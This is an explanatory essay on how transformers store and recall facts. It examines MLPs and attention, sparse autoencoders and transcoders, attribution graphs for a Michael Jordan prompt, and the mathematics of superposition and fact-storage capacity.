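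These fact-specific heads changed the most. Even in the second-to-last snapshot, their overlap with the final model's was only 0.2. Two sets of 99 heads with that overlap would share 33. Much of the model's training lies between the two snapshots, so the change needn't have been sudden. But OLMo could answer most of the questions long before then. When the answer was a place or something similar, it was right 80 percent of the time after about 100 billion tokens. When the answer was a person, it reached that level after about 290 billion. The model apparently kept changing which heads it used for facts it could already recall.

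Hakimi and colleagues report that the MLPs were more stable. This fits the idea that MLPs hold the facts while attention learns how to retrieve them, but the comparison is uneven. Each of the 32 MLPs counts as one component, though its thousands of neurons could change roles without changing the role of the whole block. The method also estimates contributions from the model's activity rather than by disabling components.

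Two other studies examine when the components involved in fact recall develop during training. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model's recall of facts about individuals stopped improving for a while early in training. To study this plateau, researchers restarted the training with attention patterns copied from different stages of an earlier run. They conclude that the attention circuit for extracting facts forms during the plateau, before recall improves. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) examined models that learn new facts in further training. Attention heads that move information to the answer's position were almost absent at first, then emerged mainly in the middle and later layers, while the share of heads devoted to the relation fell. After that, the proportions hardly changed.

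A model that has a fact in its MLPs may therefore be unable to use it until the right attention heads have formed.

### Newer models

Results from GPT-2 may not apply to later models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used 100 facts that a model could complete and looked at the last token of each fact's subject.

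In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the early MLPs had the large effect that Meng and colleagues found. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model, restoring early attention had more effect than restoring the MLPs, and that effect was concentrated in one early layer. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, so the two are not independent cases.

Choe and colleagues' second test didn't confirm the result. They held the early attention blocks in their noisy state, which should have removed the effect, but the effect hardly changed in Qwen and DeepSeek. They argue that this test doesn't suppress attention enough. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. By this measure, early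 attention in Qwen and DeepSeek mattered more than the MLPs. Choe and colleagues may be right about the second test, but their case would be stronger if they had chosen the third test before seeing the second fail.

The result also doesn't show that Qwen's attention heads store more facts. As in Pythia, the MLPs may need early attention to join the parts of the name first, and Qwen may depend more on this step. Yona and colleagues found neurons in the first six layers of the larger Qwen2.5-7B that respond to particular people, which suggests that MLPs still matter in this family.

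### Which claim holds up

The claim that models need MLPs to recall facts is well supported. Causal tracing, removing blocks of layers and the athlete study all point to early or middle MLPs at the subject's name, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia. Choe's results cast doubt only on whether MLPs matter more than attention in every family of models.

The claim that each fact sits in particular MLP weights is unproven, and its strong form is probably wrong. There is decent evidence that MLPs in one region of the network supply much of a model's information about a subject. But none of these studies found a small set of weights that contains one whole fact and nothing else, and ROME's success doesn't show that such a set exists. Sanderson's single column is still a possible way to store a fact, which is how he presents it.

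Attention can hold facts, since attention heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J have factual links in their weights. Sanderson and Sun don't say outright that attention holds none, but a viewer could easily infer it from the chapters, which assign context to attention and facts to MLPs.

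## The same fact traced with learned features

At the end of chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun recommend that viewers who want to know more search for "sparse autoencoder". They describe it as a tool researchers use to try to extract "what the true features are", even when those features overlap across many neurons. Seven months after the video came out, Anthropic published results from applying a close relative of this tool to the sentence about Michael Jordan.

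### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on vectors from a language model, such as the outputs of one MLP. It converts each vector x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each feature, and then rebuilds x from the list as well as it can. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, give a formula equivalent to these two steps:

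f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

An MLP does the same kind of calculation, so an autoencoder is also a key-value memory, with features in place of neurons. The difference is in the training. An MLP learns to help predict the next token, while a basic autoencoder learns to make this sum as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_dec usually have length 1, so training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the columns.

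The autoencoder needs the penalty because it has far more features than the vector has entries. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose vectors have 2,304 entries, Ye and colleagues used an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Without the penalty, it could use one feature for the positive part of each entry and another for the negative part, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. These 4,608 features would rebuild every vector perfectly, but researchers would learn nothing from them. This solution incurs a large penalty because about 2,304 features are active for every vector.

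But the penalty can also produce features that the model doesn't have. Suppose the vector for "Jordan" is just M + J, the sum of perpendicular unit vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan". The autoencoder can rebuild it from a "Michael" feature and a "Jordan" feature, each with an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it can use one feature along M + J, with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the full name is common in the training text and the autoencoder has spare features, the second solution is better. A "Michael Jordan" feature in an autoencoder therefore doesn't prove that the model had already combined the two names into a person.

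In the second solution, the "Michael" feature has to be inactive for Michael Jordan, so it means "Michael, except Michael Jordan". Researchers call this absorption. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for all U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles.

### Imitating the MLP

An autoencoder can show that a vector contains basketball, but not how an MLP got there from two names. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which reads the vector that enters the MLP and tries to reproduce the one that comes out:

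ŷ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = |MLP(x) − ŷ|² + a penalty on active features

Suppose an MLP adds basketball for Michael Jordan through hundreds of neurons, each of which also does other things. A transcoder could produce the same result with one feature that detects the full name and adds basketball. That feature would work exactly like the neuron in Sanderson's example, even though no neuron in the model does.

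Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design suits processes like the lookup in Pythia, where several MLPs in a row strengthen the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1.

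The shorter path is easier to read, but it can hide part of the process. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. If the model itself works this way, the cross-layer version leaves that interaction out.

To study one prompt, the team replaces the MLPs with the transcoder and keeps the attention weights and normalization factors from the original run. They then add a correction, which they call an error node, wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum:

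input to feature t = Σ (activity of source s) × (weight from s to t)

The sources are earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. Each term in the sum is an arrow in what the team calls an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team removes the weakest ones and manually groups features with similar roles.

### Two routes to "basketball"

Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model completed the sentence with "basketball", which it gave a 65 percent probability. The graph has two main routes to this answer.

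One route starts at the words "plays" and "sport". It activates features for sport in general and features that promote the name of a sport as the next word, and these raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other route starts at the name and activates features related to basketball, which raise the score of basketball and lower that of football. When the researchers suppressed the features at the start of either route, the score for "basketball" changed a lot and the other route changed much less. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second route also had a large effect on the answer.

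This agrees with the account by Chughtai and colleagues, in which the subject and the relation contribute separately and their effects add up. It also adds a step to Sanderson's example, because the features for Jordan supply only part of the answer and activate other features for basketball. Some of the features for Jordan also affect the score for "basketball" through attention heads, without any later MLP. That fits the evidence that heads can hold part of the link between a person and a sport.

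The features grouped at the name are more varied than the group's role in the diagram suggests. Ameisen and colleagues label the group "Michael Jordan and other celebrities". It includes features that respond to "Michael", a feature in layer 1 that already detects the pair "Michael Jordan", and features for other famous people. It also includes features that respond to both Jordan and unrelated things. One of these features is more active for the word "synergy" than for Michael Jordan.

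The layer 1 feature is the closest match to Sanderson's neuron. A feature like this is useful because a general basketball feature can't work on the sum of two names, for the same reason a basketball neuron can't. The team found the same restriction in arithmetic. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect a sum of 5 in one step. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead has features for particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these activate features for sums ending in 5. A feature for "Michael Jordan" could be the same kind of intermediate step for names.

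### Names the model knows and names it doesn't

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it had no record of him. Training on prediction encourages the first answer, because a sport usually comes next in such a sentence. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model not to guess like this when it answers users.

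The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default, strengthen this group. When the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general features for known people and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" group.

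The team tested this by changing the features in the model. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

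The same features may explain a false answer about a real person. The model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name but hadn't learned which papers he wrote. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

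In the athlete study, Pythia's early MLPs produced longer vectors for known names than for invented ones. The Haiku results suggest how a model could use such a difference, though they come from a different model and a later stage of processing.

### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues report how closely their transcoders imitate the models. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

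Errors in early layers affect later ones. When the team ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and without corrections, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which left out the easiest predictions.

With the corrections, the output always matches, but the error nodes themselves are unexplained. In one example, a cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61, meaning 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and 39 percent from error nodes. A graph for the same prompt with separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37. Removing weak arrows and features usually loses about another 20 percent of the explanation. These figures are for other prompts, so the share for Michael Jordan could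 be higher or lower.

A graph can also reproduce the output while misrepresenting how the model computes it. To check for this, the team changed features in both the original model and its imitation. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs also don't explain attention patterns. They can show information moving from "Jordan" to "of", but not why "of" attends to "Jordan".

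Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the published examples are mostly successes. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of tools for making such graphs from open models, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

### A forecast from 2023

The Google DeepMind team behind the athlete study thought an extremely wide autoencoder might well learn a feature for each person, such as "is Michael Jordan". But they doubted this would explain how the MLPs look up an athlete's sport. If a feature is a combination of many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, explaining the computation would require understanding all those neurons.

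The first part of the forecast has mostly come true. A transcoder learned a feature for the pair "Michael Jordan", though in a different model and alongside several less specific features. The penalty also makes such features more likely, so finding one is weaker evidence that the model itself represents Jordan as one thing.

The second part has held up better. A transcoder goes further than an autoencoder because its weights show which inputs activate the "Michael Jordan" feature and what the feature adds. But those weights are the transcoder's, not the model's. Ameisen and colleagues write that "a complex set of mechanisms" seems to supply the information about Jordan at his name, and they cite the athlete study for the same observation. Their graph summarizes the lookup in readable form but doesn't show how the original neurons carry it out.

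### Features against simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that the detector hadn't seen in training. Detectors based on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which take little compute and are trained directly on the model's vectors. Because of this and related work, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

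Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the test couldn't show whether autoencoders find the right features. He argued that even a perfect list of features might not produce a detector that generalises better than an ordinary probe. A member of the team replied that the problem was the size of the gap, because a good autoencoder should have come close if harmful intent is a concept the model uses. The team had also based its decision on other failed applications and known faults, such as absorption and missing features.

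Another commenter suggested that the model may have its own concept that is close to, but not the same as, harmful intent. An autoencoder could find that concept correctly and still score lower than a probe, because the probe learns from the human labels used for scoring. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a direct test of "true features", though it doesn't make the autoencoder more useful for the task.

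*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar disappointments. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. The study doesn't rule out other uses. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that more ambitious autoencoders may be worth pursuing, even if the current ones aren't great. By December 2025, the change at Google DeepMind went beyond autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes his team's move from trying to understand whole models to work that they can test on concrete safety problems.

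### Comparing features with neurons

Ye and colleagues tested whether autoencoders are better than the neurons a model already has. They ran SAEBench, a set of standard tests for autoencoders, on five models. The table shows some results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, including those for a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token. The last column is for neurons in a network with random weights.

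| Measure | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| How well a few features detect a known concept | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Separating two correlated concepts | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Share of the MLP output's variation reproduced | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

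For the first measure, a language model describes what a feature responds to, then uses the description to predict when the feature will be active in new text. The autoencoder scored only 0.07 higher than the neurons. On absorption, where lower is better, the neurons scored 0.000, the transcoder 0.025 and the autoencoder 0.087.

These small gaps support the paper's title less than they seem to. A network with random weights scored 0.679 on the first measure, about 0.10 below the autoencoder and only 0.03 below the neurons. The margins of error for this measure were around 0.25 in each direction. A tie between neurons and autoencoders means little on a test that doesn't reliably separate a trained network from a random one. The autoencoder's largest lead was in separating correlated concepts, but Ye and colleagues found those scores highly unstable.

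One author also examined 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, and found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons in the top-ten version, 15 of the autoencoder's features and 27 of the transcoder's. In this small test, neurons were about as readable as autoencoder features, but transcoder features were readable nearly twice as often. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word. Features for broader concepts were about equally common in all four groups.

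Ameisen and colleagues got a less favourable result for neurons. They set weaker neuron activity to zero and found that transcoders did substantially better than the remaining neurons on every measure. The two studies used different models and tests, but the last row of the table may explain part of the disagreement, because it shows that the ten most active neurons reproduce only 16 percent of the variation in the MLP's output. Individual neurons can therefore be fairly readable even when it takes many of them to explain what the layer does.

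Other work gives some support to both approaches. Yona and colleagues found neurons for famous people without using an autoencoder, while Kamath and colleagues used autoencoder features to change a model's answer about bananas.

### One true list of features

Researchers hope that these tools recover a model's true features, but they haven't shown it. If there were one correct list, a larger transcoder should add to the features that a smaller one had found. But Ameisen and colleagues saw features become more specific as their transcoders grew. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. Instead, there were several features for saying "during", each for a different context.

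Different tools also produce different lists. When Ye and colleagues compared the directions that neurons and transcoder features write, 66 percent of the transcoder's features had no neuron with a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more, and only about 3 percent had one above 0.9. We would expect this if the model spreads its features over many neurons and the transcoder separates them correctly, but also if the transcoder invents features. Ye and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. They cite earlier work in which autoencoders found interpretable features even in a transformer with random weights.

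Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* found that cross-layer transcoders reveal interesting structure, but also found hints that different sparse models may break up the same mechanism differently. In the discussion with Marks, a member of the Google DeepMind team compared autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into groups that may be useful without being the only correct ones. Marks largely agreed and wrote that he had always treated autoencoders this way.

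## How many features and facts a layer can hold

Sanderson and Sun suggest that a clean Michael Jordan neuron may be rare because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. Chapter 7 ends by arguing that superposition lets a model store far more ideas than its vectors have entries, and suggests that this might explain why larger models do so well. The geometry is sound, although the video's demonstration of it was wrong, but the inference from many directions to many stored ideas is much weaker.

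### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* has two features and a single number h to store them in. One feature adds 1 to h and the other subtracts 1. The network reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works if only one feature is active, but if both are, they cancel and both outputs are 0, as if neither feature were present.

Suppose each feature is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the other. The expected squared error is then 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002. Using the whole dimension for one feature and ignoring the other would give an error of 0.01, 50 times as much. If each feature is active half the time, the two errors are equal, and sharing the dimension no longer helps. The low error depends on ReLU, because without it the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variation unexplained, however rare the features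 are.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and rebuild it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

The networks gave some features a dimension of their own, made others share, and dropped the rest. The split depended on how rare and how important the features were. Features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, such as pairs of opposites, triangles and pentagons. In a triangle, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If one feature is active, the other two get a dot product of −0.5, which ReLU removes, so the network reads all three correctly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel to zero, and the network can't distinguish this from none being active.

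Sanderson and Sun attribute the fact that features don't show up as single neurons to superposition, but there are other possible reasons. If two perpendicular features each have their own neuron and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features are still perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks with enough neurons for every feature. Some neurons still responded to several features because of their random initial weights. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore weak evidence that a model has more features than neurons.

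### The demonstration with 10,000 vectors

In the video, Sanderson started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran a program that nudged them closer to perpendicular. The final plot seemed to show every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart.

Sanderson withdraws this result in the written lesson. The program minimized a cost function that barely penalized dot products near 1 or −1, so some pairs of vectors had become almost parallel or opposite and were easy to miss at the edges of the plot. He writes that he now thinks it's impossible to fit 100,000 vectors into 100 dimensions this way. The demonstration had 10,000, so the extra zero is probably a typo, but 10,000 don't fit either.

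The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, proves this. Take N vectors of length 1 in n dimensions and put all their dot products in an N × N grid. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, so the diagonal adds up to N, and so do the grid's eigenvalues. At most n of the eigenvalues can differ from zero, because the vectors have only n dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and that total is smallest when n eigenvalues are equal to N/n each. This gives at least N²/n. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) other entries gives

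average squared dot product ≥ (N − n) / (n(N − 1))

At least one pair must have a squared dot product as large as the average. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, that average is at least 0.0099, so some pair has a dot product of at least 0.0995 in absolute value. The angle between those two vectors is either at most 84.3 degrees or at least 95.7 degrees. To keep every pair between 89 and 91 degrees, no squared dot product may exceed 0.0003, and the formula then allows at most 103 vectors. Even the range of 85 to 95 degrees, which Sanderson and Sun use to introduce the idea, allows at most 412.

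The bound also explains why the plot looked so convincing. Random vectors in 100 dimensions have an average squared dot product of 0.0100. The program could lower that only to 0.0099, but it could change how the total was spread over the pairs. If the vectors had gathered on 100 perpendicular axes, with 100 vectors on each, 99 percent of the pairs would be exactly 90 degrees apart, the other 1 percent would have dot products of 1 or −1, and the average would be exactly the minimum. Something close to this must have happened. At least 480,000 of the 50 million pairs had to lie outside the range of 89 to 91 degrees for all the others to lie within it. Sanderson calls them "a few pairs", and they would be easy to miss on a plot of 50 million.

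### Why the claim holds in larger spaces

The Welch bound limits the number of vectors in n dimensions only if n × cos²θ is less than 1, where θ is the smallest angle allowed between any two vectors. For 85 degrees, this holds only up to about 130 dimensions. GPT-3 has 12,288, so the bound doesn't limit the number of vectors at that angle.

We can use random vectors to estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions fit. In 12,288 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.009 in size. For the vectors to be less than 85 or more than 95 degrees apart, it has to be at least 0.087, almost ten times as large, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²². Since N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, we could draw about 70 billion vectors before expecting one pair outside the 85 to 95 degree range. If we draw far more vectors and delete one from each such pair, over 10²¹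 remain.

These estimates agree with those of Nick Yoder, a viewer whose calculations Sanderson and Sun added to the correction. Yoder puts the number for GPT-3 at well over 40 billion and probably above 10¹⁷. He gives more than 10¹⁰⁰ for 116,000 dimensions, a size he considers plausible for newer OpenAI models. He also found that the demonstration's range of 89 to 91 degrees is very strict, with little to gain below about 250,000 dimensions. About 5 percent of random pairs in GPT-3's space fall outside that range.

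Sanderson and Sun attribute the exponential growth to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. As lecture notes from Princeton University state it, we can map N points linearly into a space whose number of dimensions is proportional to (log N)/ε² and change every distance by a factor of at most 1 + ε. The lemma is about distances, and *Longest path search*, a blog, notes that it doesn't obviously match the packing problem one to one. But it implies what the chapter needs. Start with N perpendicular unit vectors in N dimensions, and include the origin as a point. For any two vectors,

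u · v = (|u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²) / 2

If the map changes each squared distance by at most a fraction δ, the dot product moves from 0 by at most 2δ, so the vectors stay nearly perpendicular. The number of dimensions grows with log N, so the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. According to slides from the mathematics institute SLMath, Larsen and Nelson proved in 2017 that some sets of points need that many dimensions, up to a constant factor. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) calls the classical guarantees "somewhat meagre compared to practical situations", so in practice a space may hold more vectors than the theorems guarantee.

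### How many features can be active together

A direction is useful to a model only if later layers can tell whether its feature is present. Suppose a vector x is the sum of several features, where feature j has direction wⱼ and strength fⱼ. Taking the dot product with the direction of feature i gives

wᵢ · x = fᵢ + the sum of fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) over all other active features j

The sum on the right is interference. Each term is small, but they add up. The table assumes 40 billion features with random directions in GPT-3's space, each with strength 1 when active. The model counts a feature as present if its dot product is above 0.5.

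| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features that seem present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | fewer than one |
| 50 | 0.06 | fewer than one |
| 100 | 0.09 | about 600 |
| 200 | 0.13 | about 1.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | about 1.6 billion |

With 50 active features, the model can read the vector almost perfectly, but with 100, false detections outnumber real ones six to one. Such numbers are plausible, since Ameisen's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, though these were spread over all the layers. A model could handle more active features if it had fewer possible ones, or if it gave features that often occur together directions closer to perpendicular.

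Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out the general rule. They ask how many dimensions n a layer needs to represent N features, of which at most k are active, so that a fixed linear readout recovers every one with a small error. Leaving out constants, the answer is

enough: k² log N

necessary: (k² / log k) × log(N/k)

For a fixed number k of features active together, the number of possible features N can therefore grow exponentially with the width n, as the chapter says. But for a fixed N, a layer ten times as wide can have only about three times as many features active together. At a given width, N falls steeply as k rises, because log N is roughly proportional to n/k². If a layer had room for 10²⁰ features with k active, doubling k would leave room for only about 10⁵.

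The upper formula comes from a simple construction. If every pair of directions has a dot product below ε/k, then k active features can't interfere by more than ε in total. The lower formula is harder to prove because the direction that reads a feature needn't be the direction that represents it. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a readout for "cat" can still be exact if it's perpendicular to "happy". It's therefore enough for each readout to be nearly perpendicular to all the other features. Sanderson and Sun make the stronger assumption that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

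The theory of compressed sensing shows that a better decoder can recover the features from about k log(N/k) dimensions by searching for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the vector. The required width then grows in proportion to k instead of k². But a neuron in the next MLP can't run such a search, and Garg and colleagues show that its bias and non-linear function don't significantly raise the number of features a layer can store.

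### Computing new features

Sanderson and Sun extend the argument to the neurons inside the MLP. They suggest that GPT-3's roughly 50,000 neurons per layer might detect orders of magnitude more features than that. This may be true, but the number of features doesn't grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks of a fixed depth that must be able to compute any task from certain families of yes-or-no tasks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a network of width n can compute at most about n²/log n such features, again leaving out constants. For a width of 10,000, this is about 11 million. A layer that only has to store the 11 million answers needs a width proportional to the logarithm of that number, which is about 16. Computing new features therefore requires a much wider network than representing features that another layer has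 already computed.

Adler and Shavit's limit applies when a network must be able to implement any selection of tasks, because the weights then have to specify the selection. This is consistent with the method in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Hänni and colleagues, which detects every pair among many features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. A network that detects all pairs doesn't have to record which ones matter, so random groups of features are enough. Storing largely arbitrary facts, such as athletes' sports, is more like implementing an arbitrary selection of tasks than detecting every pair.

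### What a fact costs

The same reasoning gives a minimum price for facts. Suppose a model must learn one answer for each of F subjects, and each answer can be any of V possibilities. There are V^F possible sets of facts, and the model needs a different setting of its parameters for each. It therefore needs at least

F × log₂ V bits

It takes about 2,400 bits to store which of three sports each of the 1,500 athletes in the Pythia study plays. If the answer can be any of 50,000 tokens, each fact takes 15.6 bits. Superposition can't reduce the number of bits needed, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the network arranges its vectors.

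The space has room for 70 billion directions, but the network doesn't have enough weights to read each of them with its own neuron. That would take a matrix with a separate row for each direction, which would have about 860 trillion entries, nearly 5,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has.

Experiments on trained models also show that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated that the models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) used random strings, which a model can only memorise, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size could hold at most about 22 billion facts of 15.6 bits each, if it stored nothing else. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites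 both studies as evidence that trained models store facts at the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor.

### MLPs built to hold facts

Measurements of capacity don't explain how an MLP gets so close to the limit, so some researchers set the weights of a fact-storing MLP by formula and count the parameters it needs. For F facts with about F possible answers, the ideal number of parameters is proportional to F log F.

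Storing facts without superposition can take many neurons. In the theory for *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Huang, Nichani and colleagues give every subject, relation and answer its own perpendicular direction. They use three neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers take 3 million neurons. This design is convenient for proofs, and the MLP can find any part of a fact from the other two. But Huang and colleagues note that if directions may overlap, the number of parameters can be nearly proportional to the number of facts.

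The more efficient design they refer to comes from Nichani, Lee and Bietti's *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), which also contains the experiments on facts in attention layers. The proven guarantee for this design falls short of the ideal by a factor of up to log¹¹ F. For a million facts, that factor is over 3 trillion, though most of it comes from limits of the proof rather than the design's actual performance.

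*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, December 2025) closed most of the gap with a two-part design. A gated MLP, the encoder, turns the vector for a subject such as "France" into a short code whose length is proportional to log F, where F is the number of facts. A matrix, the decoder, then expands the code into a vector close to the one for "Paris". A short code is enough because, by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, random projection into about log F dimensions keeps the answers distinguishable. The encoder has to produce about log F arbitrary numbers for each of the F facts, which takes about F log F parameters. In experiments, the design needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues, and its size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as that of MLPs trained in the ordinary way.

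The exponential packing in Sanderson's argument is useful here because it keeps the codes short, but the layer still has to produce a separate code for every fact.

Capacity also depends on how well separated the answer vectors are. Dugan and colleagues developed a measure of this, called decodability, which predicted the size an MLP needs with an R² above 0.97 for both trained and constructed MLPs. Spreading the answer vectors more evenly cut the number of parameters needed by a factor of up to 32 in the worst cases. But it also made the MLP more sensitive to small changes in its input and harder for transformers to use.

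To make a one-layer transformer use the constructed MLP, the team had to remove the residual connections, which would have let information bypass the MLP, and fix the attention layer's value and output matrices so that attention couldn't store the facts. The transformer then recalled over 99 percent of the facts. This result shows that an MLP can serve as a fact store in a controlled setting, but the changes also show that the researchers expected an ordinary transformer to store facts elsewhere if it could.

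The design from July 2026 is simpler. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start with a memory that compares the incoming vector x with the stored vector kᵢ of every subject and adds up the answers vᵢ:

output = v₁ (k₁·x)² + v₂ (k₂·x)² + … + v_F (k_F·x)²

Squaring reduces interference. If another subject's vector has a dot product of 0.1 with x, its answer gets a weight of 0.01. A gated MLP with random input weights A and G can approximate this sum:

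MLP(x) = B (Ax ⊙ Gx), where B = v₁ (Ak₁ ⊙ Gk₁)ᵀ + … + v_F (Ak_F ⊙ Gk_F)ᵀ

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. In Sanderson's example, the first matrix tests whether the input represents Michael Jordan. In this design the tests are random, no neuron represents a particular person, and every fact is spread over all of B, but the MLP can still retrieve each fact. The design is similar to the hypothesis that Pythia's early MLPs scramble names before later ones look up the sport, although here a single MLP does both.

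Garcia and colleagues prove a lower limit for the margin, the lead of the right answer over the closest wrong one:

margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / P)

P is the number of neurons times the width, or a third of the MLP's parameters, and C is a constant. The formula assumes that the vectors for subjects and answers are spread evenly across all directions. As long as the second term stays below 1, the model retrieves every fact, so F log F can grow in proportion to P.

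Garcia and colleagues found that the margin has to stay clearly above zero inside a transformer, because attention delivers a slightly noisy version of the subject's vector. If the noise is limited, this changes only the constant. Their best design, which fits the weights to the stored vectors instead of choosing them at random, still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP. The design by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as Garcia's best design. Inside a one-layer transformer, Garcia's best design came within a factor of 3 of trained MLPs.

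These constructions use invented facts and at most one transformer layer, and the remaining gap in efficiency suggests that training finds a better method.

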